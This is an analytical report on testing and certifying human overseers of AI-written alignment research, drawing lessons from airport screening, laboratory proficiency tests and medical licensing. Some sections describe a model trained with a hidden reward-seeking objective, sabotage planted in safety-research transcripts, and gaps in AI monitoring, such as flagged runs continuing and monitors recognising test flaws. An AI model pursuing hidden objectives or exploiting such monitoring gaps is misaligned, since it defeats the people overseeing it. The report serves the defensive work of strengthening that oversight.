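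The originals may have flaws of their own. A candidate who finds one should get credit for it, so someone independent has to check each objection to a supposedly sound paper before marking it as a false alarm. Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review to reduce this risk, but the BMJ experiments show that peer reviewers miss many errors.

### Hidden objectives in models

Researchers can plant faults in AI models as well as in papers. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. The model aimed for high scores from reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training, even where they favored the wrong answers. Three teams worked out the objective. The fourth did not, but it could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training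 data.

A game like this could supply exam questions with known answers, because the trainers planted the hidden objective themselves. Nobody can say for certain whether an ordinary model has one. A candidate could investigate the model directly or, as the job more often requires, read an AI-written investigation of it and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The examiner would have to mark the reasoning as well as the answer, because an investigation can be careful and still miss a hidden objective, or careless and still correctly report that there is none.

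The supply of such questions is limited. An exam with 40 flawed papers and 40 sound ones is feasible, but training 40 models with different hidden objectives and 40 without any would be much more expensive. Several reports about one model would not be a substitute, because a candidate who worked out the answer from one report could use it for the others. Each model also loses its value as a test once its objective becomes public. An objective that trainers plant may leave different traces from one that arises by accident, so success in the game is only partial evidence that someone could find an accidental objective.

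Anthropic's game tested methods for investigating models. A research agenda written in 2025 proposed testing the judgment of safety researchers more generally. A group of them would receive faulty research outputs or a faulty model, without being told what was wrong, to see whether they caught the flaws. The reasoning was that people who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find subtle ones. But someone who finds all the simple flaws may still miss the subtle ones, so the test was better suited to warning of poor judgment than to certifying anyone.

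The author later wrote that the specific experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might, and did not spell out the reasons. Based on a short early description, two other safety researchers had tentatively supported mainly the idea that somebody should test this, and less the proposed test. More recently, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that people using AI help to review AI safety research with planted flaws did not do significantly better than chance.

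### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed. Ecologists use similar reasoning to count the fish in a lake: they release some marked fish and see what share of them turn up in a later catch. Suppose an examiner plants 10 errors in a batch of AI-written papers. A reviewer finds 6 of them, along with 9 errors that were already there. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds,

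6 ÷ 10 = 9 ÷ total natural errors

so the total is 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, and 6 natural errors remain unfound.

With so few planted errors, the estimate is very uncertain. A reviewer who finds 6 of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. Since the reviewer also found 9 natural errors, the total number of natural errors could be from about 10 to 34, leaving between 1 and 25 unfound. If the reviewer had found 60 of 100 planted errors, the range for the total would be about 13 to 18. Both ranges for the total ignore chance variation in the number of natural errors found, which could have been, say, 7 or 11.

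The estimate also depends on the 9 natural errors being real. If 3 of them are mistaken objections, the reviewer has found only 6, and the estimate falls to 10 natural errors with 4 still unfound. The examiner therefore needs someone to check every claimed error, and in alignment research this checking may be as hard as the original review.

The main weakness is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, which planting more errors and checking carefully can't fix. The table shows what happens if this assumption is false. In every row, the reviewer has found 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 natural ones, so the examiner always estimates that 6 natural errors remain.

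| Reviewer's detection rate for natural errors | Natural errors in total | Natural errors still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 15% | 60 | 51 |

If natural errors are half as easy to find as planted ones, the examiner thinks 6 remain when there are 21. There is some evidence that natural errors are harder to find, which is the more worrying possibility. In *SoundnessBench*, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every proposal with an inserted flaw but was too lenient with natural flaws. An author's own checks also tend to remove the obvious natural errors before a paper is finished. *FLAWS* similarly filters out planted errors that an AI can find, but nobody has shown that the remaining ones are as hard for people to find as natural errors are.

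The estimate can also be wrong if the planted errors are a different mix of kinds from the natural ones. Litvak's AI systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors. Suppose they had also found 40 natural errors in the same papers. The estimate would be 40 ÷ 0.93 = 43 natural errors, with only 3 left to find. But all seven planted errors they missed were omissions. If most of the natural errors were omissions, the systems would have found a smaller share of them, and many more than 3 could remain. Separate estimates for each kind of error would help if the examiner had planted enough of each. Litvak doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

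To test the assumption, an examiner could include some papers whose natural errors were discovered later and compare the reviewer's detection rates for natural and planted errors. If the reviewer caught 30% of the natural errors and 60% of the planted ones, the examiner could use 30% in future estimates. The correction would be only as good as the collection of natural errors, which would exclude any that people have not yet discovered.

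### Flaws that nobody would think to plant

An examiner can plant only flaws that someone can think of. If the papers also contained five errors of a kind unknown to the whole field, the estimate above would still be 15, because the reviewer would find none of them and the examiner would have planted none of that kind. A candidate's detection rate also leaves out such errors. This is a serious objection for alignment, where AI errors may differ in kind from human ones.

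Using natural errors from real papers avoids part of the objection, since no examiner had to invent them. According to Xi and colleagues, one such collection contains 91 human-annotated errors in 83 papers. It is small because the work is slow. Authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong with it, and critics of published papers are sometimes mistaken. Someone must also have found a natural error before it can be used, so a candidate may have read about the most famous ones. For now, most natural errors are also made by humans. The medical set in *FindTheFlaws* is closer to what an overseer needs because AI models made the mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws in their collection may differ from those of a model trying to deceive.

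Letting AI models invent the errors also widens the range. Xi and colleagues gave the models no list of error types and asked only for something that would undermine one of the paper's claims. DeepSeek found 39% of Gemini's errors and 28% of GPT-5's, which suggests that the two models' errors differed in difficulty. An examiner could therefore get more variety by using several models and some human writers. People still have to confirm each error, so the examiner will have to leave out any they can't recognise.

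A certifying body can at least measure how candidates cope with flaws that are new to them by teaching its course with some kinds of flaw and keeping others back for the exam. Suppose a candidate finds 32 of 40 flaws of the kinds the course covered, but only 8 of 20 of the others. Her overall detection rate is 67%, but her 40% rate on the kinds the course didn't cover is a better guide to how she would do with an unfamiliar flaw. Even that rate may be too high, because the examiners understood those flaws well enough to write them, and she may have met some of them elsewhere.

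The examiner should also record every objection candidates make to supposedly sound papers. Most will be false alarms, but if later research exposes a new kind of flaw, the examiner can find the old papers that have it and check whether any candidate had noticed.

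## Planted-error checks in airports, laboratories and AI companies

An exam measures what people can do when they know someone is testing them. Overseers will do most of their work without that pressure, and perhaps with less care. Airports and some laboratories deal with this by mixing test items into ordinary work, so staff can't tell which items are tests until afterwards. An AI company could do the same with flawed papers, and researchers proposed two versions of this idea in 2026.

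### Projected weapons at airports

At many airports, a computer occasionally adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the object was a test. If it was, the weapon disappears and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener misses a test weapon.

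In the European Union, screeners who detect too few of these images must take extra training. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar rule, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditor. Managers check scores monthly and send anyone below a secret target for remedial training.

The best evidence on what the scores mean comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. One question was how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of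 0.7. That is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for anyone. A standard formula gives the number of images that a higher target requires:

images needed = images now × [target × (1 − current reliability)] ÷ [current reliability × (1 − target)]

A reliability of 0.9 would take 93 × (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) images, or about 359. (Buser and colleagues' unrounded figures give 357.) By the last six months, it would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. The average detection rate had risen so high that most screeners' scores were close together. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year.

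Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on projected images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. If a typical screener finds 79% of the items, one who scores a standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation lower about 72%. The scores do predict real detection, but the difficulty of the test mattered much more. The odds of finding an item were 88% lower in the hardest covert tests than in the easiest.

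Screeners also found more of the projected weapons than of the real ones, so finding 90% of projected weapons doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found visible artifacts in one projected image in six, although these had only a small effect on detection (*Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, 2025). Planted errors in papers could have the same fault if the altered passage reads differently from the text around it.

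The airport's data also don't include false alarms, because the system didn't separate bags rejected by mistake from those rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. Every screener saw projected weapons, so there was no comparison group to show whether the practice improves detection.

Even a well-designed check can lapse. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports sent no projection results to the TSA's national database in 2013. Some had switched the system off for long periods because the software didn't work with their new X-ray machines.

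### Laboratories and tests they can recognise

Medical laboratories in the United States have to analyse test samples as well as patients' samples. For most kinds of analysis, an approved testing organisation sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory has to get at least four right. Staff must treat the samples as they would a patient's and may not compare answers with another laboratory. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, faces sanctions and may have to stop offering that analysis.

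Pistillo and colleagues cite this system as a precedent for planting flaws in AI companies. But the samples come from the testing organisation, so staff generally know which samples are tests. The results show how well a laboratory performs when its staff make an effort, which may be better than its usual performance.

Federal rules also require a yearly test for each person who checks cervical smears (slides of cells) for signs of cancer. The test is closer to an exam than to a hidden check. The reader has two hours to classify ten slides and needs 90% to pass. A reader who classifies even one slide with cancer or a serious precancerous change as normal fails. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test. After a second failure, they must retrain and take a 20-slide test, and colleagues re-examine their new slides in the meantime. After a third, they must stop reading smears until they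 complete at least 35 hours of further study and pass another test.

Ten slides are very few. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, a reader who is right about 80% of slides has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, and a 61% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. A reader who is right 95% of the time would fail the first test about 9% of the time. The rules partly compensate by requiring more testing after a failure before anyone has to stop work, which would also be sensible for overseers.

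Laboratories must also check ordinary work. Before the laboratory reports results, an experienced colleague re-examines at least 10% of the smears that a technician judged normal. A company could have a second overseer review 10% of approved papers in the same way. This would test overseers on natural flaws, without anyone having to plant one, but it would find few. If 50 of 1,000 approved papers were flawed, a random tenth would contain about five, and the second overseer might miss some.

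### Samples that look like real cases

Researchers have to disguise some samples to find out how much performance changes when laboratories can recognise a test. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone, of the US Centers for Disease Control, reported doing this with thirteen laboratories that tested urine for drugs on behalf of methadone clinics. They prepared samples with known contents and had the clinics send them in as patients' samples. Error rates were high, ranging from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

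Forensic laboratories usually take recognisable tests too, but the Houston Forensic Science Center has added hidden ones. Its quality staff create evidence with a known answer and submit it like an ordinary case, in fields that include drug analysis, firearms and fingerprints. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory completed 901 such samples, and analysts identified 51 of them (about 6%) as tests. A laboratory can therefore keep most tests hidden for several years. The results don't show whether the tests made analysts more accurate, because the laboratory did not compare them with analysts who had no hidden tests. The programme was mainly meant to check the whole process, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report, rather than to license individual analysts.

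Covert tests are harder to keep secret in a small workplace. The TSA runs about 6,500 a year, mostly with testers whom local managers recruit. In 2015 it had a contractor repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. GAO reports that TSA officials suspected screeners had been recognising the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the contractor's tests may have been harder or stricter. But a small group of overseers would have a similar problem with secrecy, especially if the person who plants the errors works with them.

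A company shouldn't rely only on its own staff to run planted-error checks. The TSA's local managers oversaw both the screeners and the tests, and their results made the screeners look better than they were. The gap between their results and a contractor's shrank after the TSA began reporting the contractor's findings to the managers.

### Missing what is rare

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage screening task, in which people looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

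In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. They presumably knew that the special session was a study, so some of the improvement may have come from extra care. The cause hardly matters to a certifying body, because in an exam where half the papers are flawed, flaws are common and candidates know they are being tested. Candidates will probably find a larger share of flaws in the exam than at work.

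According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people seem to become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, which reduces both hits and false alarms. They also seem to look at fewer of the objects in each image. Similarly, an overseer who has approved 30 sound papers in a row might need stronger evidence to reject the next one, and might not open its code.

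It is uncertain how far these findings about rare targets apply to reading research. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses in these experiments were hasty key presses. People got used to answering "no" quickly, and they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An overseer who spends an hour on a paper has time to reconsider. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even with the chance to correct themselves. Reviewing research is harder than either task, and time to reconsider doesn't help a reviewer who never looked at the faulty passage.

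The most dangerous kinds of flaws in AI-written research could be rare, even though flaws overall may not be. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Illegal items were common in the game overall, so the difference came from how often each one appeared. An overseer who often finds unsuitable statistical tests could still miss deliberate sabotage that turns up once a year.

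Evidence is mixed on whether planting more targets helps people detect them, which is one reason airports project weapons into X-ray images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people did not detect more targets with extra test cases inserted than when two people checked every image. For overseers, a second reviewer might therefore be at least as useful as planted flaws, though it would take twice as much of the reviewers' time.

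If a company plants flaws to keep overseers alert, it should vary the kinds of flaw. Otherwise, overseers may get better only at finding one kind, such as sign errors.

### Apollo Research's two measures

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents, such as a code change containing a backdoor. The first measure is the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify. Companies would spread the flaws across all agent activity, including any that the monitors don't cover. The second measure covers decisions reserved for people, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. Companies would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and record how many the decision-makers override. They would report the results to the government, and outside assessors would check them. Pistillo and colleagues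 don't set a pass mark for either measure.

The measure for flaws tests a company's whole system, so it is a poor measure of any one person's performance. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. Its monitors identify 900, and people find 20 of the other 100, so 80 flaws, or 8%, get through. The company then improves its monitors so that they identify 990, and people find 2 of the other 10. The share that gets through falls to 0.8%, although people still find only a fifth of what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues are particularly concerned with how well the human reviewers do, so companies ought to report the human figure separately.

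Anthropic's safety reviewers read only flagged transcripts, so they would not normally see a flaw that the monitors miss. To test the reviewers' judgment, someone would have to put transcripts with unflagged flaws directly into their queue.

It is also unclear whether a planted flaw counts as identified if a monitor flags it but no person sees it, which can happen because people read so few of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues partly address this with a separate measure of the time between an agent's action and a human remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

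The override measure is closer to an overseer's job because it tests a person's decision about a complete proposal. Like an exam, it needs sound proposals as well as flawed ones. It will also be slow to produce useful results, because a company that makes 50 such decisions a year could plant perhaps five flawed proposals without attracting suspicion. Someone who overrides four of the five could have a true override rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

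Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted-flaw tests probably overstate how well real flaws are detected, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The drug-testing experiment supports this for people. An AI monitor that is good at recognising artificial flaws could also look more reliable than it is.

### Planted errors as a sign of tiredness

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) would use planted errors for a different purpose. They argue that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at it, because they approve one request after another and stop paying attention. They propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving anyone who misses one a break, different work or retraining.

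A single missed error is weak evidence that a reviewer's judgment has deteriorated, although it has been described as direct evidence. A reviewer who normally finds 75% of planted errors will miss one in four even when performing as usual. Three misses in a row are more informative, because that reviewer would miss three by chance only about 1.6% of the time. The errors must also be equally difficult, or a run of misses may only mean that the last few were hard.

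Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs of fatigue that can be measured without planted errors. A company could check whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or disagree with the AI less often as the day goes on. These signs take less work to collect but are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who speeds up may be tired or may have become more skilled. A planted error can help to tell which.

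Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, and that employers rotate staff between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. For an overseer, that could mean reviewing some papers each month with no AI summary or AI reviewer. Some of those papers could contain planted errors, so the practice would also produce an unaided score. They base these proposals on research into automation and don't test them. The experiments that withdrew AI assistance give some reason to expect that practice matters, but they don't show how much practice an overseer would need.

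### What a continuing check adds to an exam

A continuing check can test people during their normal work, with the usual deadlines and proportion of sound papers, and without time to prepare. It can also reveal a decline that an exam taken two years earlier could not. But it is a slow way to collect evidence about a single overseer.

Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 projected weapons every six months. Since the system added a weapon to 2.9% of bags, the average screener must have examined about 12,000 bags in that time. An overseer who takes an hour per paper would review about 1,000 papers in six months and, if flaws were planted at a similar rate, would see about 30 of them. If overseers varied as much as the screeners did in the first six months, 30 flaws would give a reliability of 0.43. Planting flaws in 10% of papers would raise the reliability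 to about 0.7, which is still too low for a decision about someone's job.

Pooling these results gives a much more precise estimate for a team than for one person. Twenty overseers with 30 planted flaws each would provide 600 results. If they found 75% of the flaws, the 95% interval for the team's detection rate would be about 71% to 79%. A company could therefore use an exam to decide who is qualified and planted flaws to monitor whether its overseers as a group are getting worse. If the group's rate fell, or one person missed far more than the others, the company could give the people concerned another full exam.

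The check would have to count false alarms, which the airport's data leave out. This takes more work, because nobody knows whether most papers in the overseer's queue are sound. The company could add a few papers that specialists have already found sound, or have specialists examine a sample of the overseer's rejections.

### Time, trust and flaws that escape

If 10% of papers contained planted flaws and had no other use, each overseer would spend 100 hours on them every six months. Airports avoid most of this waste by adding the weapon to a real bag, which the screener has to check anyway. A company could similarly put the flaw into a real paper awaiting review, then remove it and have the overseer recheck the parts it affected. Specialists would still have to write and check each flaw, but they could give the same one to several overseers if the overseers didn't discuss it.

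The effect on trust depends partly on what people know about the tests. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring their detection, and only the timing of the tests was secret. Overseers should have the same information. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also point out that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. An overseer whose pay depended on finding planted flaws would have a reason to look for signs of tampering instead of errors in the research. Using low scores to assign training rather than to set pay would weaken that incentive.

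Some overseers will still recognise tests. The company could ask them to say, with each verdict, whether they suspect the paper is a test. If they find 90% of the planted flaws in papers they suspect and 60% in the rest, the lower figure is the better guide to their ordinary work. It may be too low, though, because the flaws people recognise as tests may also be the easiest to find.

The most serious harm would come from somebody acting on a planted flaw. If an overseer approves a paper with a planted false result, other researchers might rely on it, or an AI agent might use it within minutes. Airports prevent this by revealing a missed planted weapon before the bag leaves the checkpoint. A company could hold every approved paper until software had checked it against a list of planted flaws and cleared it. Neither the overseers nor the AI agents could have access to the list, and altered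 code should stay in a separate copy that no running system uses. For a decision such as deploying a model, a second person who knew about the test would need to be able to stop the decision before it took effect.

Revealing the tests immediately also has a drawback. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who is told that no projected weapon was present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An overseer who rejected a paper and then learned that it wasn't a test might likewise withdraw a correct objection. The company should therefore investigate the objection before telling the overseer whether the paper was a test.

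## Licensing records: what examinations predict and how skill is kept current

An overseer's score on an exam or on finding planted flaws is useful only if it predicts how well she works when nobody is testing her. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have long faced this problem because they license people whose mistakes can kill. Their records show how well exam scores predict later work and what regulators do about skills that fade after the exam.

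### The argument behind an exam

Suppose an overseer gives the right verdict on 64 of 80 exam papers and receives a certificate. A company that relies on the certificate assumes that the mark is correct, that she would do about as well on another 80 papers of the same kind, that people who do well on exam papers also do well at work, and that 64 is good enough. Michael Kane, who studies educational measurement, treats validating a test as an argument with these four steps, which he calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Each step needs its own evidence. A good answer key supports scoring and a long exam supports generalisation, but neither shows that the exam resembles the job or that the pass mark is set correctly.

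A licensing body usually starts with a job analysis so that its exam resembles the job. It asks people who do the work which tasks they perform, how often, and how much harm a mistake would do, and then draws exam questions from those tasks. The US rules for nuclear reactor operators, which FindLaw reproduces, list the topics the written exam must sample.

A body that certified alignment overseers would have few practitioners to ask about their work, and those few might do different jobs. Gan and Gan point out that at machine-learning conferences, reviewers assess individual papers while area chairs reconcile conflicting reviews, and that the two tasks can require different abilities. An overseer who is good at finding the flaw in one paper might not notice that ten papers depend on the same doubtful theory, and an exam made up of single papers would not test for that.

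The choice of tasks can matter more than the precision of the score. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covers 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. It compares their scores on this exam and an earlier written one with the complaints that regulators upheld against them in their first 2 to 12 years of practice. The table shows how many times higher the complaint rate was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

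| Part of the exams | Reliability (0 to 1) | All complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.29* |
| Written problems on clinical decisions | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| Communication with patients | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | 0.66 | 0.98* | 1.00* |
| Diagnosis and management after seeing the patient | 0.54 | 1.02* | 1.01* |

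The communication score predicted complaints even though it was the least reliable of the five, while two of the more reliable scores did not. The best predictor was the set of written problems on clinical decisions, whose designers asked only about the points in each case where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect the patient. The confidence intervals for the two written parts overlap, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that an overseer's exam should concentrate on the points where a wrong verdict would change what the company does.

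A score can predict complaints across thousands of doctors and still be too unreliable to justify failing any one of them. The exam tested communication in only three or four cases, and Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a fair pass-or-fail decision would need about 10 to 14. Using that many cases would raise the score's reliability from 0.41 to about 0.7, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

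### Setting a pass mark

Most licensing bodies ask judges to choose the pass mark. In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each question. Here is an invented example with three judges and five papers.

| Paper | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
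|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: test data leaked into training data | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Flawed: unsuitable statistical test | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Flawed: conclusion goes beyond the evidence | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Sound and clearly written | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Sound but clumsily written | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The averages add up to 3.6 correct verdicts out of 5, so the pass mark is 72%. The pass mark depends on who the judges are. Individually, they would have set it at 76%, 65% and 75%. The Canadian written exam used a version of the Nedelsky method, a related method for multiple-choice questions in which judges decide which wrong answers a barely competent candidate could rule out. If the candidate could rule out two of five options, they would have to guess among the other three, so the question adds one third of a mark to the pass mark.

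An overseer's exam needs separate standards for flawed and sound papers. In the example, the borderline candidate detects 67% of the flawed papers on average and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.27. If 34% of papers at work were flawed, about 18% of the papers she approved would be flawed. Judges could agree on every estimate in the table and still set a standard that is too low to be safe, because the Angoff method has them estimate how a barely competent person would perform, not whether that performance is good enough. A certifying body should also set the standard by working backwards from the number of flawed approvals it can accept.

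The judges would have to guess more than judges in medicine do. A senior doctor has worked with many new doctors and seen some struggle. Nobody has seen a large group of rapidly trained overseers at work, so judges would have little basis for imagining a borderline one.

Records of later performance don't always show where to set the pass mark either. Tamblyn and colleagues found that complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no score below which they rose sharply. The quarter of doctors with the lowest scores received 34% of the upheld complaints, so failing all of them would still have left about two-thirds of the complaints.

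### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Patients may complain about rudeness but miss a wrong diagnosis, so some researchers have studied deaths instead of complaints. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), Norcini and colleagues describe a link between scores and the quality of later care as central to using the US medical licensing exam. Ten years later, Norcini and another group of colleagues analysed 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in the attending doctor's average score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital.

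*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. It found a reduction of 6% (95% interval 1% to 11%) for 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors. The reanalysis is a check on the method, not an independent replication, because both teams used the same records. Researchers from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, worked on both papers.

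A 6% reduction is small for any one doctor. About 2.7% of the patients died, so 6% lower odds means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The average doctor in the data had 87 patients over three years, so the expected difference is about a seventh of a death per doctor, which is too small to detect in one doctor's record. Abulela and colleagues estimate that doctors account for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death and hospitals for about 12%, which limits how much any exam for doctors could predict.

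A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined 455,120 hospital stays of older American patients under 6,898 newly trained doctors, adjusting for differences between hospitals. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on a certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%). At 30 days the difference was 3.5%.

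Gray and colleagues also had the ratings that training programmes gave the doctors at the end of their training, and these predicted none of the outcomes. This is a reason for a company not to certify overseers on the word of the researchers who trained them, even though that is much cheaper than building an exam. However, alignment mentors might be better or more candid judges than those in medicine.

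Kraiss, Al-Dulaimi and colleagues, however, found in *Failure on a Vascular Surgery Board-American Board of Surgery Examination* that vascular surgeons' exam results did not predict deaths or cardiovascular complications. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, surgeons with more years of experience had much better outcomes. All the surgeons were certified, so any who had failed an exam must have passed it later, and the study couldn't show how surgeons who never passed would have done.

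### The people who fail

Almost every study of licensing has this gap, because people who never pass the exam don't go on to practise. Abulela and colleagues acknowledge that the gap probably makes the exam look less predictive than it is. If scores and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among everyone who takes an exam, and only the top half pass, the correlation among those who go on to practise is about 0.33.

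The gap also affects the decision step of Kane's argument. Researchers can show that doctors who pass easily do slightly better than doctors who only just pass, but justifying a pass mark requires comparing people just above it with people just below it. Such a comparison is rarely possible, but the Canadian exam allowed one because 52 doctors who never passed were licensed anyway while the rules were changing. Tamblyn and colleagues don't report complaints against those doctors separately. At the average rate there would have been only about ten, too few to show much.

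Surgery provides a better comparison because US surgeons can practise without board certification. Among 44,290 surgeons who first tried for certification between 1976 and 2017, those who never obtained it faced severe disciplinary action against their licences at about three times the rate of those who did (2.49 against 0.77 cases per 1,000 surgeons a year). This suggests that the exams identify some people who are more likely to cause trouble. But surgeons without certification may also end up in worse jobs, and disciplinary action often has little to do with surgical skill.

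A certifying body for overseers could close this gap at little risk by having candidates who failed its exam review the same papers as certified overseers, with nobody acting on the failed candidates' verdicts. Nobody would let doctors who had failed their exam treat patients for the sake of research. If candidates just below the pass mark reviewed papers as well as those just above it, the mark would be hard to defend.

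### Few overseers and late outcomes

The medical studies needed many practitioners. Tamblyn and colleagues analysed 22,585 years of practice, with 696 upheld complaints. Fifty overseers working for five years would provide 250 years of practice and, at the same rate, about eight complaints, which is too few to show which exam scores predict good work.

A company could get more information by having specialists re-examine a random sample of each overseer's verdicts and comparing the results with exam scores. If the true correlation were 0.4 and the company could measure both things perfectly, it would need about 47 overseers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Neither measure would be perfect, though, and errors in measurement weaken a correlation:

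measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam × reliability of work sample)

With a reliability of 0.8 for the exam and 0.5 for the sample of work, the measured correlation would be

0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.25

and the company would need about 120 overseers. Several companies might have to pool their results, which would require them to use the same exam.

More overseers wouldn't make it easier to find out which verdicts were wrong. A death in hospital is a fact whatever the examiners believe, but specialists who re-examine a verdict on alignment research usually give only another opinion, and the outcomes that would settle the most important verdicts may come too late to help. The extrapolation step would therefore rest largely on how closely the exam resembles the work. Tamblyn and colleagues' results show how unreliable that can be, because scores for examining a simulated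 patient predicted nothing even though the task closely resembles a doctor's job.

### Rules that require recent practice

A licence records what someone could do on the day of the exam. In Gan and Gan's model, skill fades unless practice or training renews it. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice for this reason.

The rules for operators of US nuclear reactors are among the strictest. *Conditions of licenses*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires power reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and every handover procedure. The plant must certify that the operator's qualifications are up to date.

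Operators also have to keep passing tests. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires a comprehensive written exam every two years and an operating test every year. Under the rules in eCFR, an operator who doesn't pass can't renew the licence. Gan and Gan add that operators practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary. Emergencies are too rare for operators to get this practice on ordinary shifts.

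Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and may do them in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient.

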